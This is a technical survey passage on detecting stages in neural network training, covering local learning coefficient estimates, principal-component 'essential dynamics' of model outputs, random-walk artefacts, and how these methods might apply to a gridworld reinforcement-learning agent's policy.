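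None of this much weakens the case for using the theory to look for stages. Skalse himself thought it might give a good account of phase changes in training, and Murfet said that was where he saw its value. Skalse's objection that the theory concerns the limit of infinite data is more relevant. Murfet answered that only experiments can show whether the formula works at a given n. The toy model had pleasantly surprised him, but he considered the question open for large models. Murfet also sees a wider gap between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling than Skalse, who believes the two behave much alike.

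Vaintrob's later objection, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, is more serious for stage detection because it applies even to a perfectly Bayesian learner. The free energy formula holds the number of parameters fixed while n grows, but real networks have so many parameters that, in the worst case, the formula might need exponentially many examples to become accurate. Exact degeneracy is also fragile. Adding 0.0001w² to the loss w⁴ changes the LLC from 1/4 to 1/2, because the quadratic term dominates close enough to zero. But with far fewer than a hundred million examples, the posterior is too wide for that term to matter, and it behaves as if the LLC were still 1/4. In that case, the exact LLC describes a regime that training never reaches.

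Vaintrob gives two cases where he believes the formula fails at realistic sizes: a network that learns modular addition, and the factorization of weight matrices like those in trained networks. He leaves out much of the mathematics for the second. He concludes that LLC estimates are informative, but that jumps between singularities are often the wrong explanation for them. If he is right, a rise in the curve could still mark a real change in the network, but the free energy formula would give no reason to expect one.

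*Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025), by a self-described newcomer, adds that large networks rarely get near a minimum. It suggests that the noise in gradient steps might have a similar effect to degeneracy, because training can't distinguish parameter settings whose losses differ by less than the noise. Nobody has yet developed this idea into a theory of stages.

### Finding the plateaus

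Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, the journal version of their 2024 study, describe Bayesian learning as an analogy that guided their method. They expected a large network to change more gradually than the toy model, with brief pauses between one change and the next. Their procedure looks for the pauses:

1. Estimate the LLC at each checkpoint.
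2. Smooth the curve lightly with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth curve by assuming that nearby points have similar values.
3. Differentiate the smoothed curve with respect to the logarithm of training time.
4. Find the points where the absolute value of the derivative has a local minimum, and keep those where it is below a small threshold. These are the stage boundaries.

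The smoothing is essential because differentiation magnifies noise. If two checkpoints are 5% apart in training time and each LLC estimate has an error of about 1, the slope between them has an error of nearly 30 per unit of log time. The real slopes can be smaller than that. The language model's estimate rose by 8.6 between steps 8,500 and 17,000, an average slope of about 12. Too little smoothing therefore produces spurious plateaus, but too much erases short stages such as the language model's third, in which the LLC estimate fell by only 1.6 between steps 6,500 and 8,500.

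The threshold determines how flat the curve must be to mark a stage boundary. The derivative passes through zero at a peak or trough, so these points meet any threshold. Where the curve only rises more slowly for a while, whether it counts as a boundary depends on the threshold. A threshold chosen for one network also does not carry over to another. In the second stage of Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer, the estimate rose by an average of about 40 per unit of log time, compared with less than 2 in the last stage of the language model.

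The procedure can miss stage boundaries if checkpoints are too far apart. The language model's first boundary is at step 900, so checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps would have missed it. Extra checkpoints help only if the estimates are precise enough to distinguish real changes between neighbouring checkpoints from estimation error.

The time scale matters because the derivative with respect to log t is t times the derivative with respect to t. A rise of 1 per thousand steps is a log-time slope of 1 at step 1,000 and 50 at step 50,000. In log time, slow drift late in training can therefore hide a pause. Suppose the LLC rises by 2 per thousand steps at step 10,000, by 1.2 at step 20,000 and by 2 again at step 30,000. The per-step slope has a minimum in the middle, but the log-time slopes are 20, 24 and 60, with no minimum there. Peaks and troughs in the LLC curve occur at the same steps on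 both scales, so boundaries at these turning points are more robust to the choice of scale than boundaries at slowdowns.

To test whether a boundary is real, a reader can vary the smoothing, threshold and time scale and check whether the boundary moves. Hoogland and colleagues report similar divisions in training runs with different random seeds, so noise alone is an unlikely explanation. This similarity doesn't rule out a distortion that is the same in every run, such as the effect of the strong localization they needed to get stable estimates.

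The Bayesian analogy also fits only some of what Hoogland and colleagues found. In three of the ten stages, the LLC estimate and the loss both fell. The main terms of the free energy formula can't account for such a transition, although they note that lower-order terms might play a part.

### Two conventions for boundaries

This procedure places stage boundaries at the plateaus of the curve. Elliott and colleagues' gridworld work instead treats the plateaus as phases and places the boundaries at the rapid changes. (Chen and colleagues use "phase" to mean a region of parameter space.) The table applies the two boundary conventions to the same invented curve.

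| Training steps | LLC estimate | Gridworld convention | Transformer convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2,000 | flat at 10 | first phase | boundary somewhere here |
| 2,000–3,000 | rises to 30 | phase transition | main part of a stage |
| 3,000–8,000 | flat at 30 | second phase | boundary somewhere here |
| 8,000–9,000 | rises to 60 | phase transition | main part of a stage |
| 9,000–12,000 | flat at 60 | third phase | boundary somewhere here |

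Converting from the transformer convention to the gridworld one means finding the point within each stage where the curve is steepest and calling it the transition. A stage with two steep parts contains two transitions, and one with only a gentle drift may contain none. Converting the other way means placing a boundary at the flattest point of each phase. This works well when the plateaus are brief, as Hoogland and colleagues expected. On a plateau of 5,000 steps, noise in the estimates largely determines which point is flattest, so reporting the plateau's start and end is better.

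The choice of convention affects how the curve compares with an agent's behaviour. If the agent switches goals at step 2,500, the switch coincides exactly with a transition under the gridworld convention but is hundreds of steps from the nearest boundary under the transformer convention. Someone using the transformer convention might conclude that the LLC did not detect the switch.

A more demanding test of a stage is whether behaviour changes where the curve is steep and stays the same where it is flat. Finding that behaviour changed during a stage is also not enough, because transformer stages cover the whole of training, so every change falls inside one of them, and the language model's last stage takes up about two-thirds of its run. LLC estimates are least reliable during rapid change, so estimates from the plateaus on either side are better evidence that the LLC changed than the values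 in between.

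## Principal components of a model's outputs over training

Essential dynamics doesn't need a sampler because it uses only the network's outputs, which can be computed exactly at any checkpoint, even when the network is changing fast. The resulting curve is hard to interpret, because a process with no stages can also produce turns that look like evidence of stages.

### From outputs to a curve

Hoogland and colleagues described the method in the first version of their study, in February 2024. It works as follows:

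1. Choose n inputs and keep them fixed. If the network returns m numbers for each input, its outputs at checkpoint t form a vector a(t) of mn numbers.
2. Compute a(t) at each of T checkpoints and make these vectors the columns of a matrix.
3. Centre the matrix by subtracting the average column, ā, from every column. Call the result A.
4. Find the leading eigenvectors u₁, u₂, u₃ of AAᵀ. These are the principal components, or PCs. PC1 is the direction in which the outputs vary most over training, PC2 is the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on.
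5. Calculate each checkpoint's score on each component, sₖ(t) = uₖ · (a(t) − ā).
6. Smooth the scores over time, plot them against each other in pairs, and look for turns.

Three components give three plots. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed each score with a Gaussian-weighted average of nearby values. For the language model, they roughly tripled the width of the average over the first 30,000 steps.

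The matrix AAᵀ is very large if mn is large. The much smaller matrix AᵀA has the same nonzero eigenvalues, and its eigenvectors are the scores, up to scale. Its entries are the dot products between pairs of centred checkpoints, so the scores depend only on how the checkpoints lie relative to one another.

A turn in a plot of principal components can mark a change in what a network is learning. Suppose a network learns one lesson in the first half of training and an unrelated lesson in the second half. Its outputs move one unit along one axis, then one unit along a perpendicular axis, at constant speed. PC1 is the sum of the two movements, which measures overall progress and accounts for 80% of the variance. PC2 is the difference between them and accounts for the other 20%. Because PC2 rises during the first lesson and falls during the second, the plot of PC2 against PC1 is an inverted V,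 with its corner at the switch between lessons.

### What changes from proteins to networks

The calculation is the same as in Amadei and colleagues' work on lysozyme. *Principal component and clustering analysis on molecular dynamics data* explains that the name "essential dynamics" arose because the large collective motions are often essential for the protein's function. The same may not hold for a network, whose outputs could vary a lot in ways that hardly affect what it does.

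A longer simulation of a protein in equilibrium gives a better estimate of the same principal components. Training has no equilibrium to sample, so continuing the run changes the components and therefore the scores of checkpoints already plotted. The average output over a run also mixes the outputs of early and late networks, and may not resemble the output of any checkpoint.

The checkpoint schedule also matters more. In the two-lesson example, PC1 lies at 45 degrees to each lesson's direction when the checkpoints are evenly spaced, but only 17 degrees from the first lesson's direction when 90% of them fall in that lesson. The corner is still at the switch, but the components point in different directions and so can't be interpreted the same way. Researchers often save checkpoints more densely early in training, which gives early changes extra weight in the same way.

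### Cusps, vertices and forms

Hoogland and colleagues looked for several geometric features in the plots. In the table, x(t) and y(t) are the two scores in one plot, and a prime means a derivative with respect to t.

| Feature | Plain description | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Cusp | The curve stops and makes a sudden turn | x′ = y′ = 0 and x″ = y″ = 0 |
| Osculating circle | The circle that fits the curve best at a point | radius 1/\|κ\|, where κ = (x′y″ − y′x″) / (x′² + y′²)^(3/2) |
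| Evolute | The path of the circle's centre as the point moves along the curve | (x − y′r, y + x′r), where r = (x′² + y′²) / (x′y″ − y′x″) |
| Vertex | The curve briefly behaves as if it were orbiting a fixed point q | the first three derivatives of the squared distance to q are zero |
| Form | A single point that explains a cusp or vertex in every plot at the same time | its projection is the cusp, or the centre of the vertex's circle, in each plot |

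The curve (t, 1 − t²), an upside-down parabola, has a vertex at t = 0. The osculating circle there has radius 1/2 and centre (0, 1/2), and the squared distance from the curve to that centre is 1/4 + t⁴. At t = 0.1, the distance has changed only from 0.5 to 0.5001. The evolute is (−4t³, 1/2 − 3t²), which has a sharp point at t = 0. In practice, the researchers found vertices by looking for such sharp points in the evolute and for places where many neighbouring points had nearly the same osculating circle.

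Their definition of a cusp is too strict because it requires the second derivative to be zero. The standard textbook cusp, (t², t³), turns back sharply at t = 0, but its second derivative there is (2, 0). Zero velocity is enough for the connection with vertices, since the squared distance from this cusp is t⁴ + t⁶, whose first three derivatives are also zero at t = 0. This probably made little difference, because they identified cusps by looking for sharp points.

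The form is the most ambitious of these ideas. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that it may represent a heuristic, a rough solution the network can learn quickly on some inputs. Suppose gradient descent soon brings the outputs on those inputs as close to the heuristic as they will get, while slower learning continues elsewhere. The distance to the heuristic then reaches a minimum while the loss keeps falling. A form could therefore mark the end of a stage that the loss curve doesn't show. However, they assume, rather than derive, that this minimum is flat enough to count as a form.

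They also formally define q to be a form at time t if the first three derivatives of the squared distance from the curve to q, now measured with all three scores together, are zero. In three dimensions, this condition excludes very little, because it gives three linear equations for the three coordinates of q, and these have a solution at nearly every point of a typical curve.

Requiring a cusp or vertex in every plot has the opposite problem. If the condition holds exactly in all three plots, then each score must satisfy

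(sₖ − qₖ)sₖ′ = 0 and (sₖ′)² + (sₖ − qₖ)sₖ″ = 0

Together these equations imply sₖ′ = 0 for every k, so the projected outputs would have to stop moving. Hoogland and colleagues didn't see that in their transformers, so the forms they report can only be approximate. They checked the first equation by comparing the form's coordinates with scores that weren't at a turning point. Some matched exactly, but others were off by 10, such as a score of −31 against a coordinate of −21.

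They used forms to support stage boundaries they had already found with the LLC, and did not interpret features that appeared in only one plot. That was sensible, because individual plots can be very misleading.

### Turns that a random walk produces

In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) analyzed what PCA does to a random walk, a path with no stages. Each step is independent of the earlier ones and has an average of zero. Yet in a space with many dimensions, the walk projected onto its principal components follows a smooth curve with regular turns.

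Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost exactly perpendicular. A random walk's positions at times s and t share only the steps up to the earlier time, so if each step has length 1, their dot product is approximately min(s, t). Every such walk therefore has practically the same matrix of dot products, and so practically the same principal component scores.

The inverse of this matrix has 2s along the diagonal and −1s next to them, apart from one corner. Multiplying it by a list of values h(t) gives 2h(t) − h(t − 1) − h(t + 1). When h is a cosine, the result is the same cosine multiplied by a constant, so cosines are its eigenvectors. After centring, and for a long walk, the scores are

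sₖ(t) ∝ (1/k) · cos(πkt/n)

The variance of component k is proportional to 1/k². These terms sum to π²/6, so component k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the total variance.

PC1 moves steadily from one extreme to the other, while PC2 moves away from its starting value and then returns. Plotting PC2 against PC1 gives a parabola that turns exactly halfway through the walk, and plotting PC3 against PC1 gives a cubic with two turns. These are Lissajous curves, which are made by plotting one sine or cosine wave against another.

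The halfway turn also has a geometric explanation. The first half of the walk is perpendicular to the second half, like the two lessons in the earlier example. But the first quarter is also perpendicular to the second quarter, and so on down to single steps, so the halfway point stands out only because of where the analysis starts and ends.

| Path | PC1 share | PC2 share | PC3 share |
|---|---|---|---|
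| Ideal random walk | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Hoogland and colleagues' language model | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Their regression transformer | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Two lessons in turn | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

A large share of variance in the first few components is therefore not evidence of simple development. The random walk has no preferred direction, yet its first three components explain 83% of its variance, compared with 78% for either transformer. The ratio of PC1's variance to PC2's isn't much better evidence, since it is four to one for both the random walk and the two lessons.

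Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein confirmed the formulas by simulating 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The formulas hold even if the steps don't follow a bell curve, as long as their randomness is spread over many more directions than there are steps. Momentum, which makes each step partly repeat the last one, leaves the shares unchanged for a long enough walk. With a constant drift, PC1 follows the drift and the remaining components behave like those of a walk without it. A pull towards a minimum changes these results only after the walk has gone far enough for the pull to balance the noise. The walk then wanders at a roughly constant distance from the minimum, and the curves gradually lose their smoothness.

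They also trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, for 150,000 steps. In the middle of training, the paths of its parameters closely resembled those of a random walk. The main difference was that PC1 had a larger share of the variance, particularly at the end of training. But the network clearly learned a great deal, reaching 71% accuracy on held-out images. A network can therefore learn while its curve looks like a random walk's, but such a curve is no evidence of when the learning happened. These results are about parameters, and outputs may behave differently, particularly if a few patterns account for most of the noise in them.

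Neuroscientists have encountered the same problem in recordings of brain activity. Shinn (2023) wrote about such "phantom oscillations", and Dyer and Kording (2023) argue in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that an intuitive low-dimensional picture can mislead. PCA finds directions of high variance, which needn't correspond to the most natural explanation of the data.

Hoogland and colleagues knew about this work and said that Lissajous curves should be the "null hypothesis" for essential dynamics. They hoped that requiring a feature to appear in every plot would guard against artefacts. This requirement helps less than one might expect, because halfway through an ideal random walk, the PC1–PC2 and PC2–PC3 plots both have a vertex, and both circles are centred on the average of the whole walk. Only the PC1–PC3 plot rules out a form, because its curve passes straight through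 the average without stopping. The halfway point would also pass their check on the scores perfectly, because PC2 is at a turning point and PC1 and PC3 equal the coordinates of the centre.

Their other evidence for a form is a plot of the squared distance between the network's unsmoothed outputs and the form, which should have a flat bottom. At the halfway point of the random walk, the distance to the average has a rounded minimum, so the walk fails this test. But moving the centre along PC2 makes the minimum as flat as the formal definition requires, at least when measured within the three components. A flat bottom is therefore convincing only if the plots had already fixed the centre.

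### Telling a real turn from an artefact

The easiest check is to plot each score against time and compare it with the cosine that a random walk would produce. Hoogland and colleagues found that many of their transformers' leading scores resembled cosines only during parts of training. This counts against a pure random walk, but the cosine-like parts still need another explanation before their turning points can be treated as stage boundaries.

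A better test is to change the period analysed. Suppose a plot of steps 0 to 10,000 has a turn at step 5,000. If the turn is an artefact of a random walk with evenly spaced checkpoints, repeating the analysis on steps 0 to 6,000 will move it to step 3,000. If the network changed direction at step 5,000, the turn will stay there.

One can also measure changes of direction without PCA, by calculating the cosine of the angle between the change in outputs over one interval and the change over the next. In the earlier example, this is 1 during a single lesson and 0 across the switch. In a random walk it is close to 0 everywhere, so a real turn should show up as a drop from a clearly higher value. Over short intervals, noise makes up much of each change and can hide the pattern, so it is worth trying several interval lengths.

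Repeating the training run with new random seeds does little to show whether a turning point in the principal components is an artefact. All high-dimensional random walks of the same length turn at the same time when plotted this way, so an artefact will reappear in every run.

The simple cosines don't apply when checkpoints are unevenly spaced or steps shrink during training. One can instead simulate random walks with the same checkpoint schedule, the same average distance between neighbouring checkpoints and similarly correlated noise, then apply the same smoothing and feature search to them as to the real run. If the simulated walks often produce a comparable feature at about the same time, the feature in the real run is weak evidence of a stage.

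Smoothing and checkpoint spacing can also change whether a feature looks like a cusp or a vertex. Smoothing rounds off sharp corners, which can turn a cusp into a vertex, while wide gaps between checkpoints make a rounded bend look sharp. Varying both shows whether the distinction is meaningful in a particular run.

None of these checks shows what caused a turn. A network can change direction because it has started to learn something new or because the learning rate changed. Telling these apart requires comparing the network's behaviour before and after the turn.

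### Related methods

Olsson and colleagues used a forerunner of essential dynamics in their 2022 study of in-context learning, a language model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. They applied PCA to the losses on individual tokens (words or pieces of words) over training. Hoogland and colleagues credit them with the first use of this approach to study how transformers develop. Olsson and colleagues saw a sharp turn in the plots for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Using more checkpoints, Hoogland and colleagues found that the turn in their own model was rounded rather than sharp.

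Losses contain less information than outputs. A token's loss depends only on the probability that the model gives to the correct token. If probability moves from one wrong token to another, the loss stays the same but the output vector changes. Outputs, unlike losses, can also be computed for inputs that have no correct answer.

*Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) applies singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, to the changes in a network's parameters between neighbouring checkpoints. Each resulting "mode" is a direction in which many parameters move together, with a strength that varies over training. The paper then estimates how much each mode changed the outputs, using the derivative of the outputs in that direction at the parameters the network had reached.

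Working with updates removes the random-walk artefact, because the steps of an ideal random walk are perpendicular and equally long, so no mode stands out and no cosines appear. However, a mode describes parameter movement, and a large movement may have little effect on behaviour. Honarvar tested this on 51 checkpoints of Pythia-70M, a public language model with about 70 million parameters, by trying to reconstruct the total change in its outputs from five of the 50 modes. Choosing the modes with the largest effect on outputs gave an R² of 0.73 (1 would be a perfect reconstruction), while choosing those with the most parameter movement gave 0.13.

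A reconstruction can fit a model's outputs closely and still get its most likely next token wrong. With 20 modes, R² was 0.97, but the reconstruction's most likely token did not match the trained model's in any of 128 test contexts. R² measures the fit across all 50,304 possible tokens, whereas the most likely token depends only on which one scores highest. Essential dynamics could have the same problem, since three components that capture most of the variance may leave out the small differences that determine a network's preferred output.

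Honarvar also tested whether training depends on the leading modes. On a small task where a transformer had to recall which token followed an earlier one, he repeated training from the same starting point but prevented movement along chosen modes. After 7,000 steps, accuracy on new examples was 96% in normal training and 30% with the leading mode blocked. When he instead blocked a mode with similar parameter movement but less effect on the outputs, accuracy was 89%. He had to complete a training run to find the modes, so this method can't identify an important direction in advance. However, it gives stronger evidence that training depends on a mode than a turn in a plot does.

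His results on checkpoint spacing matter for interpreting individual components. When he reduced the gap between checkpoints from 1,000 steps to 100 in a similar small task, the average number of modes needed for 90% of the effect on outputs rose only from two to three, but the directions of the modes changed considerably. The overlap between the five leading modes and those from the 100-step result was 0.85 at a spacing of 200 steps, 0.74 at 500 and 0.53 at 1,000, where 1 means that the two sets span the same space.

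For Pythia-70M, increasing the number of checkpoints from 51 to 101 raised the number of modes needed from 13 to 21, so even the number of modes had not stabilized. Honarvar therefore claims only that a small number of modes is enough at the spacings he tested. Output PCA doesn't use differences between checkpoints, so it may be less sensitive to spacing, but its components still depend on the checkpoint schedule. Before interpreting a component, a researcher should check that it still appears when half the checkpoints are left out.

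## Essential dynamics applied to a policy

No published work appears to apply essential dynamics to a reinforcement-learning agent by running PCA on a policy's outputs across the checkpoints of one training run and looking for stages in the curve. Elliott and colleagues calculated their gridworld agent's full policy during training, which is all the method needs, but used it to measure how far the agent was from phases they had already described.

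Some studies come close to applying essential dynamics to a policy. In *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies*, Faccio, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) trained a network to generate the parameters of policies that controlled simulated bodies such as a swimmer and a hopper. They fed each policy the same 200 probe states, joined its actions into a vector and applied PCA to the vectors from all the policies. Early in training, the generator could produce only bad policies. Later, given 20 different target returns, it produced policies that traced a path from the worst region of the plot to the best. However, that path is ordered by target return rather than training time, so it has no stage boundaries.

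*What About Inputing Policy in Value Function* (2020) follows agents through training, but it applies PCA to a learned summary of each policy instead of the policy's outputs. In the resulting PCA plot, policies from five training runs started in the same region and then diverged.

The nearest case is *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026), which tracked the log-probabilities of tokens in a fixed set of reasoning traces during reinforcement learning. For most tokens, a straight line over training fitted the changes with an R² near 0.8, and the fit tended to be better for tokens that changed more. Fitting a line to every token describes the whole curve with a single component. PC1 is the best single-component description, so it should explain roughly 80% of the variance or more, compared with 61% for an ideal random walk. A curve that straight is unlikely to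 show distinct stages, at least in the behaviour that these traces sample.

A network's outputs can follow a nearly straight path during training while its internals follow a more complex one. *Learning to Foresee* (2026) applied PCA to quantities inside language models and found that their movement was spread over more directions under reinforcement learning than under on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's feedback on the model's own outputs.

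### An example with two states

The following invented example shows what the method would produce for a simplified gridworld agent. The cheese is directly to the right of the mouse in state 1, and above and to the left of it in state 2. The phase names come from the gridworld work. In phase 1 the agent goes up or left at random, in phase 2b it heads for the top-left corner, and in phase 3 it heads for the cheese.

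| Phase | State 1 (up, left, down, right) | State 2 (up, left, down, right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½, ½, 0, 0 | ½, ½, 0, 0 |
| 2b | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

Each policy is a vector of eight numbers. Phases 1 and 2b differ by ½ in four of them, so the distance between them is √(4 × ¼) = 1. Phase 3 is √2 away from both. The angle at phase 2b is therefore about 69°, so the path partly doubles back. This happens because the agent first raises its probability of going up in state 1 from ½ to 1, then lowers it to 0.

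Three points lie in a plane, so two components describe them completely. If each phase supplies a third of the checkpoints and the transitions are short enough to ignore, PC1 explains 70% of the variance and PC2 explains 30%. PC1 runs from the midpoint of phases 1 and 2b to phase 3, and mainly represents going right in state 1. PC2 represents going up instead of left in both states. Phases 1 and 2b have the same PC1 score, so a plot of PC1 against time would not show the first transition.

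The components change when one phase supplies most of the checkpoints. In this table, phase 1 scores 0 on both components, and the sign of each component is arbitrary.

| Checkpoints in phases 1, 2b and 3 | Variance, PC1 and PC2 | PC1 scores of phases 1, 2b and 3 | PC2 scores of phases 1, 2b and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 70%, 30% | 0, 0, 1.32 | 0, 1, 0.50 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 71%, 29% | 0, 0.49, 1.40 | 0, 0.87, −0.22 |
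| 10%, 80%, 10% | 71%, 29% | 0, −0.49, 0.90 | 0, 0.87, 1.09 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 85%, 15% | 0, 0, 1.32 | 0, 1, 0.50 |

When most checkpoints come from phase 1, PC1 rises at both transitions and looks like a measure of steady progress. When most come from phase 2b, PC1 falls at the first transition and rises at the second, although the agent went through the same policies. The variance shares are nearly the same in both cases, so checking them would not reveal the problem. The three points form the same triangle in every row, and only the axes rotate. Distances and angles between plateaus are therefore safer to interpret than scores on a single component.

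### When a corner marks a plateau

A set of k plateau policies spans at most k − 1 dimensions, because the difference between any two of them is a combination of the k − 1 differences between one policy and each of the others. Three components are therefore enough for four plateaus. With more plateaus, the leading three components may miss a plateau whose policy differs from the others in only a few states.

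The transitions can add dimensions and corners to the path. Suppose that, on the way from phase 1 to phase 2b, the agent learns to go up in state 1 before it learns to in state 2. The path then leaves the plane of the three phases and makes a right-angled turn at a policy that the agent holds only briefly. The path can also have a plateau without a corner, for example if the probability of going up rises from ½ to ¾ in both states, stays there for a thousand steps and then rises to 1.

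A corner marks a plateau only if the path stays there for a while. A plot of one component against another doesn't show this, but a plot of the distance between neighbouring checkpoints against time does. Hoogland and colleagues considered a similar approach for transformers, because in the standard account of stagewise development a system moves from one critical point to the next and its path should stop at each. They didn't expect neural networks in general to behave this way, so they looked for forms instead. The gridworld agent's long plateaus fit the standard account better, so for an agent like this it makes more sense to look for places where the path slows down.

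### Choosing the states

*Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (2019) distinguishes between summarizing a policy by its outputs in chosen states and summarizing it by what happens when the agent acts, such as the final state of an episode. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (2020) used the second kind of summary to compare checkpoints. Early updates changed the agents' behaviour most, and behaviour changed more overall when the training algorithm allowed larger updates.

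Essential dynamics requires a fixed list of states so that each coordinate has the same meaning at every checkpoint. But the list can include situations the agent no longer reaches, where its outputs may drift without affecting its behavior. It can also omit situations the agent reaches only late in training. The reasoning traces in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* have this second weakness because the model produced them before reinforcement learning began. A sensible compromise is to collect states from checkpoints throughout the run, add rare situations, and then keep the list fixed.

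It is hard to say how many states are enough. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) cites evidence that a few probe states carry enough information for learning complex locomotion. But Faccio and colleagues optimized their probe states so that another network could predict a policy's return from its actions. States chosen that way may not be enough to distinguish two policies with the same return but different goals.

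The states also need weights. Multiplying a state's outputs by √d before running PCA gives that state weight d. In the gridworld, weighting all states equally gives the 120 arrangements with the cheese in the top-left corner only 0.8% of the total weight. But these arrangements make up about 40% of starting situations when 60% of training episodes place the cheese at random and the rest put it in that corner.

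Weighting states by how often they occur in training makes policy changes in rare states look small. If state 1 in the example has 5% of the total weight and state 2 has 95%, the distance from phase 2b to phase 3 shrinks from 1.41 to 0.45, while the distance from phase 1 to phase 2b stays at 1. The change of goal then looks less than half as large as the change before it. Training frequencies work for explaining changes in return, but equal weights, or extra weight on rare states, are better for finding new goals.

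### Probabilities or logits

A policy network usually computes a score called a logit for each action, then converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit in a state leaves the policy unchanged, so anyone using logits should first subtract their average in each state.

Even then, logits and probabilities can give very different curves. With two possible actions, raising the probability of one from 50% to 99% increases the difference between their logits by 4.6. Raising it from 99% to 99.99% adds another 4.6, although the probability changes only about a fiftieth as much. A curve made from logits can therefore keep moving on a plateau where the agent only becomes more certain of what it already does.

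The advantage of logits is that they show changes in actions the agent almost never takes. If an action's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, a curve made from probabilities hardly moves, but the rise could be an early sign of a switch. Hoogland and colleagues used logits for their language model, but probabilities are better for dating changes in what an agent does.

### Equally good actions

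Many policies can earn the same return. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) call the set of policies with the same value in every state a *null space*. They measure its size by the largest policy change possible within it.

Policies in the gridworld can differ widely and still be optimal. The mouse and the cheese are in different rows and different columns in 12,100 of the 14,520 arrangements (83%), and each of these arrangements has two equally good moves. Two optimal policies that choose different moves in all of them are about 156 apart in output space, while the closest pair of policies from phases 2b and 3 is only about 73 apart. In principle, drift among optimal policies could therefore move the curve more than twice as far as a change of goal, without changing the return.

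Elliott and colleagues found that the policy changed very little during the final phase, so drift may not be a serious problem in their runs. Elsewhere, there are several ways to reduce it:

- Add together the probabilities of equally good actions. This requires knowing which actions are equally good, and doing it for cheese-seeking alone would build the intended goal into the measurement.
- Use only states with a single best action. In the gridworld, these are the 2,420 arrangements with the mouse and the cheese in the same row or column.
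- Replace actions with outcomes, such as the probability of finishing in each cell from a fixed set of starting situations. Different routes to the same place then look the same, although estimating these probabilities may require many episodes.

Using outcomes also discards information. The switch from phase 1 to phase 2b might nearly disappear, because both policies lead to the top-left corner unless the agent reaches the cheese first.

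### Policies that keep changing

Some agents' policies keep changing even when their return has plateaued. Value-based agents estimate the value of each action and usually take the one with the highest estimate, called the greedy action. Schaul and colleagues studied two such agents on 15 Atari games and found that a single learning update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states on average for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000.

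In Pong, about 5% of greedy actions still changed with each update after performance had stopped improving. Switching between actions with identical effects doesn't explain most of this churn. It continued when the researchers fixed the distribution of training data and when they trained the network to predict observed returns instead of its own moving targets. It fell sharply when they replaced deep learning with a linear model. They suspect the cause is noisy updates to a network in which every update can affect every state. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) adds that, in agents with separate value and policy networks, churn in each can increase churn in the other.

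If the greedy action changes in 10% of states per update, it would change about 1,000 times in the average state between checkpoints saved 10,000 updates apart. Essential dynamics on greedy actions would then be very noisy. Action values, which *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* uses to represent its agents, should give a smoother curve, because a tiny change in value can be enough to change the greedy action. Averaging the outputs of several neighbouring checkpoints would also reduce the noise.

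Churn also makes slowdowns harder to find, because neighbouring checkpoints can be far apart even on a plateau. One solution is to compare policies across increasingly long gaps in training. If the agent switches back and forth around one typical policy, the distance between them soon stops growing as the gap gets longer. During a transition, the distance keeps growing until the gap spans the whole change.

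It isn't clear how much of this applies to agents like the one in the gridworld, which learned by adjusting its action probabilities directly. Schaul and colleagues thought that such agents might churn less, because their probabilities change more smoothly, but in a preliminary experiment some of them seemed to have high churn. The gridworld agent's stable phases suggest that it didn't have this problem.

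### Comparison with a hand-built distance

Elliott and colleagues' phase detector measures how far a policy is from the nearest policy that fits a written description. This works well when several actions are equally good. Phase 3 is the set of all optimal policies, so an agent that drifts from one to another stays at distance zero from that phase. The same drift appears as movement in PCA, which doesn't use such a description.

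But the detector recognizes only phases that somebody has described. If the agent spent 2,000 steps heading for the centre of the grid, essential dynamics could show that its policy had settled somewhere new. A researcher could then average the policy over that stretch, subtract the previous plateau's average policy, and look at the states with the largest differences. Each difference is the change in the probability of one action in one state, so the researcher can draw the differences as arrows on the grid. From that pattern, the researcher could write a description of the new phase and use the hand-built distance to date it more precisely.

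The two methods therefore work best in sequence. Essential dynamics finds candidate phases, and then the hand-built distance, which ignores differences that don't matter, tests whether the agent is really in one.

### What each measurement can detect

Essential dynamics can distinguish two policies that have the same LLC. Suppose the gridworld and the network are both perfectly left-right symmetric, and training puts the cheese in the top-left and top-right corners equally often. A policy that always heads for the top-left corner has a mirror image that always heads for the top-right. Reflecting the network's parameters turns one policy into the other without changing the regret, so the two have the same LLC. If an agent moved from one policy to the other, its regret and LLC would be the same on both plateaus, but its output vectors would be far apart.

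Outputs also make it easier to compare training runs because, as Faccio and colleagues point out, they don't depend on the network's architecture. A single PCA can therefore include several runs and show whether they pass through the same policies. Similar LLC curves would show only that the runs went through policies of similar complexity.

The LLC can detect parameter changes that don't affect the policy, as in the late decline in the gridworld agent's estimates. Elliott and colleagues suggest also estimating the LLC for one layer at a time, with the rest of the network held fixed. Researchers have already used these "refined" LLCs to track how the roles of individual components in transformers change. In an agent, they might reveal internal structure that its actions don't.

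The LLC also ranks policies by complexity, whereas PCA does not show which policy is simpler. In the two-state example, PCA would give the same components if the order of the checkpoints were reversed. The LLC appears in the free energy formula, but no comparable theory predicts how far apart two plateaus should be in output space.

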